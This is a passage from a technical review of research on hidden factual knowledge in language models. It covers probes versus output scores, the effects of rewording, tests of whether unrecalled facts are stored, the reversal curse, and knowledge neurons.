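The examiner has to apply the same rule to the external score and the probe. If the external score pools all three wordings and the probe uses only wording 3, both have a K of 0.75 and the gap disappears, although pooling would raise the probe to 1.00. In the bell-curve model, an external score pooled over ten independent wordings (94%) would beat a probe that used one (84%). That would show that pooling helps, not that the hidden states contain less information than the output.

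Earlier results on rewording therefore can't be compared directly with the probe's results. Faghih and colleagues found that any-wording accuracy was far above average accuracy, so the model's output clearly has room to improve, but they did not test a probe on the same wordings. Janeiro and colleagues used ParaEval to reduce the gaps between models, not the gap between a probe and a model's answers.

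### The Volvo B58 again

The question about the Volvo B58, the bus that shares its name with a BMW engine, shows how the four scores can differ. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | P(a \| q) | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
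| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Summing P(a | q) over the forms of each company's name still leaves BMW far ahead, so surface-form competition does not explain Volvo's low score.

P(True) comes much closer. Volvo and BMW tie at 0.980 when each name is scored by its best form. Gekhman and colleagues require the right answer to score strictly higher, so the tie counts against P(True). Scores this close to 1 easily round to the same number, and higher precision might have broken the tie in either direction. Another wording might also have broken it, so pooling across wordings could help in cases like this.

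The probe ranked the six answers perfectly, but its highest score is 0.465, so a classifier with the usual cut-off of 0.5 would reject all of them. The probe may also have learned to give higher scores to answers that share a word with the question, because it was trained on 500 questions about manufacturers, and products often carry their maker's name. Gekhman and colleagues removed questions that contained the full answer, but their filter kept this one because it contains only "Volvo", not "Volvo Buses".

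Testing the probe on invented subjects would help too. If it also ranks "Volvo" highest for a Volvo model that does not exist, its ranking for the B58 is weak evidence of knowledge about that bus.

### When a biased threshold hides the right answer

Sometimes the output contains nearly all the information that a probe finds, but the model's answers don't reflect it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave language models a set of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others contained a single change of meaning. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, answered "yes" every time and so scored exactly 50%.

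Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin, the model's raw score for "yes" minus its raw score for "no". They used AUC to measure how well the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion has a higher margin than a randomly chosen invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Correct answers when limited to yes or no | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | Difference |
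|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.3% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.3% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

The smallest model's margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but for both it was always above zero, the point where the answer switches from "yes" to "no". On average, it was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Moving the threshold by a single number, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four solved examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the margins back to around zero.

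Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report something similar for factual questions in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*. Even when a model gave a wrong or unsure answer, the right one was often among its high-probability candidates, and finding it did not require a probe.

#### What voting over wordings would do

Villuri and colleagues also tried 120 prompt configurations, combining five models, three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, such as "yes" and "no", accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93). The margin's ranking of the conclusions changed much less, so for this task rewording the prompt mostly shifted the margins relative to the threshold.

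A majority vote over wordings can't correct a bias that the wordings share. If a model answers "yes" to every conclusion in all five wordings, the vote is always "yes" too. The vote and its 50% accuracy would stay the same even if two of the five wordings always produced "no". Averaging the margins keeps the information that the vote loses, but the examiner still has to correct the threshold.

The other 30 configurations used arbitrary letters as labels, and in these the ranking itself could fail. When Qwen3 4B had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The ranking was almost completely reversed, which no change of threshold can fix. Gekhman and colleagues' P(True) prompt also asks for a letter, but it uses the more natural order, with A for correct, so it may well be unaffected. One prompt is not enough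 to tell.

#### Does this explain the gap in factual recall?

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output. This is convincing for their task, but the threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. K compares answers to the same question, so a bias that raises every answer's score equally doesn't change their ranking.

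The useful comparison is between the margin and P(True), since

P(True) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−margin))

when the margin is the raw score for "correct" minus that for "incorrect". P(True) rises with the margin, so the two rank answers identically. The last column in the table above is therefore the counterpart of the gap between the probe and P(True). It amounts to about 9% of the margin's AUC for the smallest model and less than 1% for the largest, compared with 14% to 57% in factual recall.

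The tasks differ too much to treat this as a contradiction. In the logic task, the prompt contains everything needed, so the model doesn't have to recall facts. Some of the probe's success also came from the conclusions alone, since a probe had an AUC of 0.817 even when the premises were missing.

The gaps in the larger models may be small partly because a probe can add little to a margin that already has an AUC of 0.98. On a harder task, working out where an ant ends up after two or three moves on a grid, the smallest model's margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe's was 0.704. The questions in Gekhman and colleagues' test were also hard, and the models got only about a fifth of them right, so a larger gap there is not surprising.

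### Multiple-choice questions

When a question lists the possible answers, a probe seems to find little extra factual knowledge. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained a linear probe to predict the right option from a model's hidden state just before it answered. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B: accuracy | Gain from the probe | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Gain from the probe |
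|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 |

The gains are large on tests of misconceptions and stereotypes but close to zero on most tests of knowledge. Park and colleagues suggest that on the misconception and stereotype tests, the models' tendency to give a definite answer overrides information encoded in the models.

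But the probe may have learned what right answers to these tests look like. The right answer to about half of the BBQ questions is "undetermined". Llama chose that option only 13% to 27% of the time, and the probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. A probe trained on labelled BBQ questions can learn to choose "undetermined" more often without any extra knowledge about the people described.

Park and colleagues also used their probes to change the model's hidden states as it answered, which raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to as much as 73.5%. This shows that the information the probe found can steer the answer, but that information could be a learned pattern rather than a stored fact. When Qwen2.5 had to write its own answers, the same method raised its accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

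The near-zero gains on knowledge tests don't contradict Gekhman and colleagues' findings, because their questions were more obscure and their models had to rate each candidate without seeing the alternatives. Park and colleagues leave other ways of prompting for future work, so we don't know how rewording would change the gains.

### Probes depend on the wording too

Adding more wordings can close the gap between the combined answers and the probe only if it improves the answers more than the probe. Several studies have tested how rewording affects probes and similar detectors, and their results differ widely.

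Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) come closest to making this comparison in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They changed true and false statements by adding typos, reordering clauses, negating them or translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on each changed version, so a difference in style between training and test statements can't explain a probe's poor performance.

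In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True) all separated true from false simple statements in their original form with an AUC of at least 0.96, so their scores differed by at most 0.04. All three got worse as the statements became less like ordinary text, as measured by how improbable the model found them. P(True) got worse fastest, with a slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the non-linear one.

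This suggests that unusual wording can create a gap where there was none. If Gekhman and colleagues' templates are awkward for the models, more natural ones might therefore narrow their gap. But the comparison covers only one model and one set of easy statements, and typos and translations are a harsher test than ordinary rewording. The probes also got worse, so the results don't support the idea that hidden states encode a stable judgment regardless of wording.

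Other studies used paraphrases but did not compare a probe with P(True). Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, tested detectors that predict whether a model can answer a question, using one machine-written paraphrase per question. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in both wordings or incorrectly in both, so a good detector should have given the same result each time. Yet the accuracy of one detector based on hidden states changed by 4.2% on HotpotQA, 7.5% on Natural Questions and 15.8% on TriviaQA, relative to its accuracy on the original questions.

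Wang and colleagues' own method uses gradients (how the model's parameters would have to change to make an output more likely). The accuracy of the version that works before the model answers changed by 3.1% to 6.5% on the same three datasets. They discarded every question where rewording changed the outcome, including the cases that matter most here, in which the output fails in one wording and succeeds in another.

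*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports the largest drop. A direction in the hidden states separated honest from dishonest responses almost perfectly on the original TruthfulQA questions, but its AUC was only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased ones. The models had been fine-tuned on wrong answers, so this is weak evidence about probes for facts in ordinary models.

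*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found a loss of 7.2% when a probe trained on original answers judged reworded answers to new questions. But the rewordings only added a phrase such as "Simply put" or "The answer is" before the answer and left the question unchanged, so a small loss is unsurprising.

These drops may occur because the hidden states contain less information about the fact in the new wording, or because the information is still there in a form the probe did not learn to use. Only retraining the probe on the new wordings, as Haller and colleagues did, can distinguish these causes. A probe trained on one template and tested on ten others would probably score too low, which would make the gap between the probe and the combined answers look too small.

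A probe may also succeed mostly by using information that isn't specific to the model it reads. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, from either its own hidden states or another model's. A model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but only where the models disagreed, and they gave no advantage on mathematics. Much of the information these classifiers use therefore seems to be shared across models, such as how hard a question is. Gekhman and colleagues avoid the problem of question difficulty because K compares answers to the same question.

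### A test with many wordings

No published study appears to have repeated Gekhman and colleagues' comparison using many wordings of each question. Doing so would take a lot of computing but little new labelling, because an answer that is right for one wording is right for all equivalent ones.

All wordings should share one list of candidate answers, drawn from samples for every wording. If the wrong answers came only from samples for the original template, P(a | q) would be compared with the model's most likely mistakes under that template but with less likely ones under other wordings, so the original would look worse than it is.

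The examiner should train the probe on several wordings and test it on facts and wordings that were not in its training data. The examiner should also reword the P(True) instruction, swap its A and B labels, and include a few solved examples, since the probe was trained on thousands. Both methods can then be scored twice, once by averaging K over the wordings and once by pooling each answer's scores across wordings before ranking the answers.

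If averaging K across wordings gives a much smaller gap than the original 40%, the four templates were unusually bad for the output. If the gap shrinks only when the scores are pooled, the output contains the information, but each wording adds noise that hides it. If the gap remains after both, that would mean P(True) makes the same mistakes across wordings while the probe does not. Rewording would then not be enough, and the examiner would still have to check whether the probe relies on a cue such as a shared name.

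A smaller test could start with the 120 or so questions per model on which the probe ranked the answers perfectly but none of the 1,000 samples was right. Asking each question in ten other wordings, with 100 samples per wording, would take no more sampling than the original experiment. If right answers appeared for many of these questions, and more often than equally plausible wrong ones, the template would have been the main obstacle to producing them, and the knowledge would be less deeply hidden than it seemed.

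## Testing whether an unrecalled fact is stored

A model may have stored a fact even if no wording of a question gets the right answer. A probe could look for the fact in the model's hidden states, but outsiders can't access those in most commercial models. In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues proposed a test that needs only the model's answers. The examiner shows the model the kind of text in which the fact probably appeared during training, stops just before the answer, and checks whether the model can supply it.

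### Encoding and knowledge

One example is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model gets the start of an article about Oasis, which breaks off at "Oasis played their first gig on 14 August 1991 at". In the first task, the model has to continue the text. The second task replaces the unfinished sentence with a question about the gig, because a chatbot might continue the text in some other sensible way.

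The model does each task eight times, and a second model grades the responses. Only responses that are clearly correct or incorrect count towards the grade:

g = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)

Three correct responses, one incorrect one and four refusals give a grade of 0.75. The model passes a task if its grade is above 0.5, and the fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tasks.

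For the fact to count as known, the model has to pass all four of these questions without seeing the article:

- Where did Oasis play their first gig?
- Where was Oasis's first show?
- Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?
- Who played their first show at the Boardwalk club?

The two questions about the place are direct, meaning the answer comes after the subject in the source text. The two about the band are reverse questions. The model answers all four with and without thinking (writing out intermediate steps before the answer). It does the encoding tasks only without thinking, so that it can't work out the answer step by step.

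The results put the Oasis fact into one of five profiles:

| Profile | Names the Boardwalk when given the article | Passes all four questions without thinking | Passes all four with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | either |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

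In the last profile, the model may have inferred the answer from other facts, or the encoding tasks may have failed to detect a stored fact. A sixth combination, in which a model answers correctly without thinking but fails both encoding tasks, made up less than 0.5% of cases for every model.

### Results on WikiProfile

Calderon and colleagues' benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions, and a check with Google Search removed questions with more than one answer. People then reviewed 237 facts for which four leading models had all failed the same question, and removed 43 as faulty.

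The researchers tested 13 models and collected about 4.5 million responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the grading, and a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample. These are the profiles for some of the models, as shares of all facts:

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 0.3% |
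| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, the models encoded 26% and 34% of all facts but failed to recall them (the paper's introduction gives a range of 25% to 33%). With thinking, these shares fell to 11% and 12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models have stored nearly all of these facts, and that most of their remaining errors are failures to recall them.

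The encoding rates apply only to this kind of fact. Developers probably feature Wikipedia prominently in their training data, so models may well have stored fewer facts from other sources.

### One success against four

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. They argue that one success in context is enough to show that a fact is stored, whereas real knowledge should not depend on how a question is phrased. But these rules would create a gap between encoded and known facts even if the article made no difference.

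Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, with or without the article, and the results are independent. Then

encoded = 1 − 0.1² = 99%

known = 0.9⁴ = 66%

This gap of 33 points comes entirely from the scoring rules and is about as large as GPT-5's. In practice, a model that passes one task on a fact is more likely to pass the others, which narrows the gap. If the model always passed or failed all six tasks together, both figures would be 90%.

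Calderon and colleagues also report results for the two direct questions alone, which removes the effect of direction. The table shows how often the models failed on facts that they had encoded, without thinking (the last column is calculated from the profiles above):

| Model | Failed at least one direct question | Failed at least one reverse question | Failed at least one of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
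| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.1% | 18.8% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 17.0% | 26.0% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 22.6% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.4% | 37.2% | 53% |

With only the direct questions, the failure rate falls by about half, though the model still has to pass both. If Gemini 3 Pro failed at least one of the two on 13.1% of encoded facts, its average failure rate on a single direct question must be between 6.6% (if it never failed both) and 13.1% (if it failed both whenever it failed one). For GPT-5, the range is 8.5% to 17.0%.

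These models seem able to reproduce some facts in context but not in answer to an ordinary question. Such facts make up roughly one in ten encoded facts when recall is tested with a single direct question, a much smaller share than in the headline figures. A fairer comparison would use the same rule for encoding and recall, such as counting a fact as recalled if the model passes at least one of the two direct questions.

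The researchers tested a pass threshold of 0.99, which requires every gradable response to be correct, and encoding stayed close to its maximum in the strongest models. A few lucky responses are therefore unlikely to explain the high encoding rates. But the stricter threshold applies equally to encoding and knowledge, so a model still has to pass one task to count as encoding a fact and four to count as knowing it.

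### Reverse questions

A reverse question has a different answer from the original question, so it is more than a rewording. It may also need extra details to narrow it to one answer. For example, "Which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival?" has several right answers, so WikiProfile's version also names the director.

Models trained on a fact in one order often can't answer questions that ask for it in the other order, a problem known as the reversal curse. In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did clearly worse on reverse questions. The strongest models encoded some facts that they failed to recall directly, and for about half of these facts they failed only the reverse questions.

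The encoding tasks ask for the same answer as the direct questions, so comparing only encoded facts could favor the direct questions. Calderon and colleagues repeated the comparison on all facts, and separately for each type of answer, such as people or places. Reverse questions were still harder than direct ones.

Calderon and colleagues then gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form. GPT-5 scored 86.0% on direct questions and 90.7% on reverse questions, although it had done nine points worse on reverse questions when it had to write the answer itself. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones. The researchers infer that models have learned the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a problem of recall.

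Multiple choice can't establish that the model has stored a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. When "Oasis" is among the options, the model can answer correctly by checking whether Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned.

Other research suggests that the order in which training text states a fact strongly affects which questions about it a model can answer. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a model trained on facts in both orders answered forward and reverse questions about equally well. This result does not establish whether the model stored each fact once or twice. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) raises the possibility that models overcome the reversal curse by storing an additional entry for the reverse question. If so, a model that fails only the reverse questions may lack that second entry rather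 than fail to recall a stored fact.

### Rare facts

Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth:

| Model and measure | Popular pages | Rarely visited pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, encoded | 99.3% | 95.8% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, encoded facts recalled directly | 82.5% | 61.2% | 21.4 |
| GPT-5, encoded | 98.4% | 90.7% | 7.6 |
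| GPT-5, encoded facts recalled directly | 77.8% | 52.9% | 24.9 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.)

They conclude that the models have stored most rare facts and that the main difficulty is now recalling them. But the scoring rules could produce the same pattern. Suppose the chance of passing each task is 90% for popular facts and 80% for rare ones, and the results are independent. The share of facts counted as encoded then falls only from 99% to 96%, while the share counted as known falls from 66% to 41%, even though the pass rate drops by the same 10 points on every task.

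Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode 4.2% of the rare facts and 0.7% of the popular ones, a sixfold difference. Its failures of direct recall were only about twice as common for rare facts as for popular ones. Rarity therefore raises the risk of an encoding failure by a larger factor than the risk of a recall failure, even though recall failures account for many more of the errors.

### Whether the source text gives the answer away

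A model might also complete the passage without having stored the fact. The article states that Oasis formed in Manchester in 1991, so a model that has stored that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played could guess the rest of the passage.

Calderon and colleagues filtered out completions that are easy to guess. For example, their filter rejects "Iran" as the next word in a passage about the Strait of Hormuz that has just given the strait's Persian name. But the filter's instructions accept "first modern Olympics" as the event that an ancient stadium in Athens hosted after its restoration, which a model could plausibly infer. Ruling out thinking doesn't fully prevent educated guesses either, because a model can make them without writing out any steps.

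Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, encoded only about 14% of the facts, so most of the answers can't be obvious from the passages alone. A larger model has more background knowledge, though, and can infer more from the same passage. A better check would use articles about events after the model's training data ended. Any correct completions would have to be guesses or inferences, and their frequency would show how much to discount the encoding rate.

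*On the Tip of the Tongue* controls for a similar problem with its first-token hints. The researchers paired questions with the same type of answer and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's answer. For a question about an Olympic host city, these might be the first tokens of "Paris" and "London". They matched the two tokens by the probability the model had assigned to each, and used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely options.

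The wrong token changed the models' answers about as often as the right one did. But the four models continued more confidently after the right token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. If stored facts always produced this preference and all other cases were split evenly, 20% to 33% of the questions would involve stored facts. This rough estimate suggests that, for at least some facts, the hint does more than help with guessing.

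The results are also harder to interpret if models store facts separately for different tasks. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that storage depends at least partly on the format of the task. A model could then complete the sentence about Oasis using information that it doesn't use when answering a question. The second encoding task reduces this concern because it is a question, but a model can fail that task and still get credit for the completion.

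### What thinking recovers

Having the model think before answering avoids the problem of a passage that reveals the answer, because the model receives no outside text. Models trained to think before answering recovered, by thinking, 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. For GPT-4.1, which had no such training and was told to reason step by step, the profiles imply a recovery rate of about 34%.

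Calderon and colleagues consider three ways in which thinking might help with the Oasis question:

- It could make the answers more varied, so that the Boardwalk comes up now and then.
- The model could infer the club from what it knows about Oasis and Manchester.
- Writing about the band's early years could help the model retrieve the stored name.

More variety alone is an unlikely explanation, because the model has to get most of its gradable responses right on all four questions. To separate inference from retrieval, the researchers looked at facts that the models had not encoded. Thinking recovered only 5% to 20% of these, which they take as evidence that thinking mainly helps models retrieve stored facts. They acknowledge that inference could also account for some of the difference, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

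The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 facts that it neither encoded nor knew directly, and it recovered about six of them. Second, thinking may have to fix only one of the four answers for an encoded fact, but it probably has to fix most of them for a fact that the model can't complete even in context. It would be fairer to compare facts for which the model had missed the same number of questions.

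Some facts would also have been recovered without thinking if the researchers had repeated the test. A model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time will get at least five of eight responses right only 59% of the time. Calderon and colleagues showed that eight responses are enough to estimate the overall share of passes to within half a percentage point, but results for individual facts can still change between runs.

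In percentage points, thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall of encoded facts by 26.4 points for rare facts and 16.0 for popular ones. The gain was 19.0 points for reverse questions and 12.0 for direct ones, which narrowed the gap between them from nine points to two. But the weaker areas also had more failures to correct. GPT-5 recovered 56% of its failures on rare facts and 72% on popular ones, so rare facts were harder to recover. The share recovered was about the same for reverse and direct questions, at 73% and 71%.

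*Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers more direct evidence of how thinking helps models answer simple factual questions. Some of the benefit comes from the extra computation that additional tokens allow, regardless of their content. The rest comes from writing down related facts, which makes the right answer easier to reach and in effect gives the model its own version of the source passage. But if the model writes false statements along the way, its final answer is more likely to be wrong.

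*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS 20B's scores on two sets of factual questions by just over one point, even though the model already reasons by default. The same instruction did not help on mathematics. The gain is small, but it suggests that better use of thinking could raise recovery rates above those Calderon and colleagues found.

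## Whether inconsistent answers come from weak storage or unstable retrieval

Two main explanations could account for why a model that has encoded a fact answers a question about it correctly in some wordings but not in others. In the weak-storage account, the model stores each fact with a certain strength and each wording adds some random disturbance, so the model recalls a strongly stored fact in nearly every wording but a weakly stored one only in some. In the unstable-retrieval account, the model may have stored the fact well but still fails on wordings that lack a working retrieval route, the internal computation that leads from a wording to the answer.

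More training on a fact should fix weak storage, but if the model has stored the fact and can't retrieve it from a particular wording, it needs training on that wording.

### A model of weak storage

Define the right answer's lead as the logarithm of its probability minus that of its strongest rival. In the DirectX example, Microsoft's lead over Intel was −1.2, 0.1 and at least 1.4 in the three wordings. The simplest version of the weak-storage account uses the same bell-curve model as the pooling example:

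lead in one wording = m + σ × noise

Here m is the fact's average lead and σ is the standard deviation of its lead across wordings. The model is right whenever the lead is above zero, so it answers correctly for a fraction Φ(m ÷ σ) of wordings.

| Average lead, in standard deviations | Wordings answered correctly | At least one of ten right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ahead | 98% | over 99.9% | 79% |
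| 0.5 ahead | 69% | over 99.9% | 2% |
| 0.5 behind | 31% | 98% | under 0.1% |
| 2 behind | 2% | 21% | under 0.1% |

A right answer that trails by half a standard deviation is almost certain to win at least once in ten independent wordings. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the language models answered the median semantic illusion correctly in 13% to 17% of variants, which would put the right answer about one standard deviation behind. This statistical model can produce a wide gap between accuracy on at least one wording and accuracy on every wording, even with no difference in routes.

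### Testing the accounts with a table of facts and templates

The wording share of variance can't settle the matter, because both accounts make answers vary between wordings. A better test puts the facts in rows and the templates in columns, and samples many answers for each cell. In these made-up examples, each cell shows how often the model names the right capital:

| Pattern | Country | "The capital of X is" | "Capital of X:" |
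|---|---|---|---|
| One strength per fact | Australia | 88% | 73% |
| One strength per fact | Turkey | 50% | 27% |
| Different routes | Australia | 88% | 12% |
| Different routes | Turkey | 12% | 88% |

In the first pattern, Australia's capital is the stronger fact and the second template is harder. Switching from the first template to the second divides the odds of a right answer by 2.7 for both countries. In the second pattern, the same switch divides the odds by 54 for Australia and multiplies them by 54 for Turkey. Assigning one strength to each fact and one difficulty to each template cannot produce the second pattern.

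To rule out sampling noise, the examiner can split each cell's samples in half and check whether both halves show the same pattern. The templates have to be the same for every fact. Faghih and colleagues repeated their runs, but they reworded each question separately, so their data have no columns shared across facts.

If the same wordings fail every time, that doesn't prove the model lacks a route from them to the stored fact, since a wording may disrupt retrieval in the same way each time the model reads it. Researchers can test this with near-copies of a failing wording, such as one with an irrelevant sentence in front. Some near-copies should succeed if the disruption is arbitrary. If the route is missing, they should keep failing, and researchers should be able to predict from a new wording's form whether it will fail.

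A missing route can also affect a whole column of the table. If a model can't answer any question that ends in a colon, one template looks very hard and no individual cell looks unusual.

### Facts that were learned well but not retrieved

Jang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of missing retrieval routes. They trained a model on statements giving the capitals of invented countries, but it named almost none of those capitals when the prompt ended in a colon. To find out why, they trained a second model that differed only in the text it was trained on before those statements.

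Before the new capitals were introduced, the first model had seen other countries' capitals only as statements. The second had seen those same capitals in five forms, including "Capital of A: B" and a question with its answer. Both then received identical training on the new capitals, always as statements. These are the results for Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters:

| Prompt | Earlier training on statements | Earlier training on five forms |
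|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

The two models seem to have learned the new facts equally well. Jang and colleagues tested the facts in the form used for training and found no detectable difference between the models in the probability of the right answer or in its lead over the strongest wrong one. Quadrupling the training on the new facts left the first model at 0.0% on the last prompt, though some improvement would be expected if the facts were weakly stored.

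The near-copy test supports the same conclusion. Whether a form worked depended on how the prompt ended. Across sixteen forms chosen in advance, the first model's accuracy rose from 2% when only the last word matched the training sentence to 97% when the last four words did. Putting an unrelated 30-token passage before the prompt did not change which forms worked.

Jang and colleagues then replaced the hidden state just before the answer. Replacing the state from "- Capital of X:" with one from "The capital of X is" raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%, and the reverse swap lowered it from 99.7% to 2.3%. States from a prompt about a different country (95.1%) or a question about currencies (94.6%) worked almost as well. Those states came from prompts about other facts, so they could not have supplied the missing capital.

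However, practice helped mainly on prompts similar to the practised forms. "- Capital of X:" only adds a dash to a form the second model had practised, and prompts that shared no pair of neighbouring tokens with the practised forms improved much less. These are also small models that learned invented facts in a single sentence form. Larger models may rarely fail so completely. Qwen2.5 1.5B, which had presumably seen more kinds of prompt in its original training, already scored 60.3% on the list prompt before any intervention.

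Yu and colleagues tried something similar with real facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on reworded questions from SimpleQuestions and tested it on up to eight wordings per question:

| Test set | Average accuracy | Every wording right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| PopQA | 14.3% → 17.0% | 3.8% → 8.1% | 24.3% → 23.0% |

They conclude that the model became more consistent on questions it could already answer, rather than learning many new facts. That seems right, but it fits both accounts. In the noise model, halving the noise would raise the chance of eight right answers from 5% to 25% for a fact half a standard deviation ahead. For a fact half a standard deviation behind, it would lower the chance of at least one right answer in eight from 95% to 75%.

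### Knowledge neurons

Other researchers have looked for where a model stores a fact. If different wordings draw on different parts of the model, that would support the idea of separate routes.

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, or MLP. Its first half computes thousands of numbers, called neurons. Its second half multiplies each neuron's value by a fixed vector for that neuron and adds the results to the hidden state. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a few of these neurons, which they called knowledge neurons, express a given fact.

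To find them, Dai and colleagues raised one neuron at a time from zero to its actual value, w̄, in 20 steps, and added up the effect on the probability P of the right answer:

score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the neuron's value. In effect, the score estimates how much probability the right answer would lose without that neuron. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then narrowed these to the neurons shared by most wordings of the fact. This left about four neurons per fact in BERT.

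Setting the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.2 knowledge neurons on average, compared with 0.1 for two facts with different relations.

Dai and colleagues discarded neurons that appeared for only a few wordings because they assumed these neurons dealt with grammar or word choice. Their method therefore can't show whether a model uses different neurons for different wordings of the same fact.

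### Different neurons for different wordings

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, kept those neurons and measured the overlap. They applied three locating methods to about 27,600 ParaRel facts in three models. Their score is

overlap = neurons found for at least two wordings ÷ neurons found for any wording

Suppose three wordings of a fact yield the neuron sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. Two of the six neurons, 2 and 3, appear in more than one set, so the overlap is 0.33. Chen and colleagues call a fact inconsistent if its overlap is below 0.1.

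| Model | Inconsistent facts, by each method | Inconsistent by all three methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% to 47% | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% to 61% | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% to 85% | 77% |

The 77% figure is about neurons, not answers. A model could use different neurons for every wording and still give the same right answer each time. The model may also not know some of the facts, since the researchers describe removing only relations that had no paraphrases. Even the "consistent" facts in Llama 3 had an average overlap of only 0.16 to 0.19. The highly significant difference that Chen and colleagues report between the two groups' scores was almost guaranteed, because they used the same score to form the groups.

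#### Edits that don't carry over

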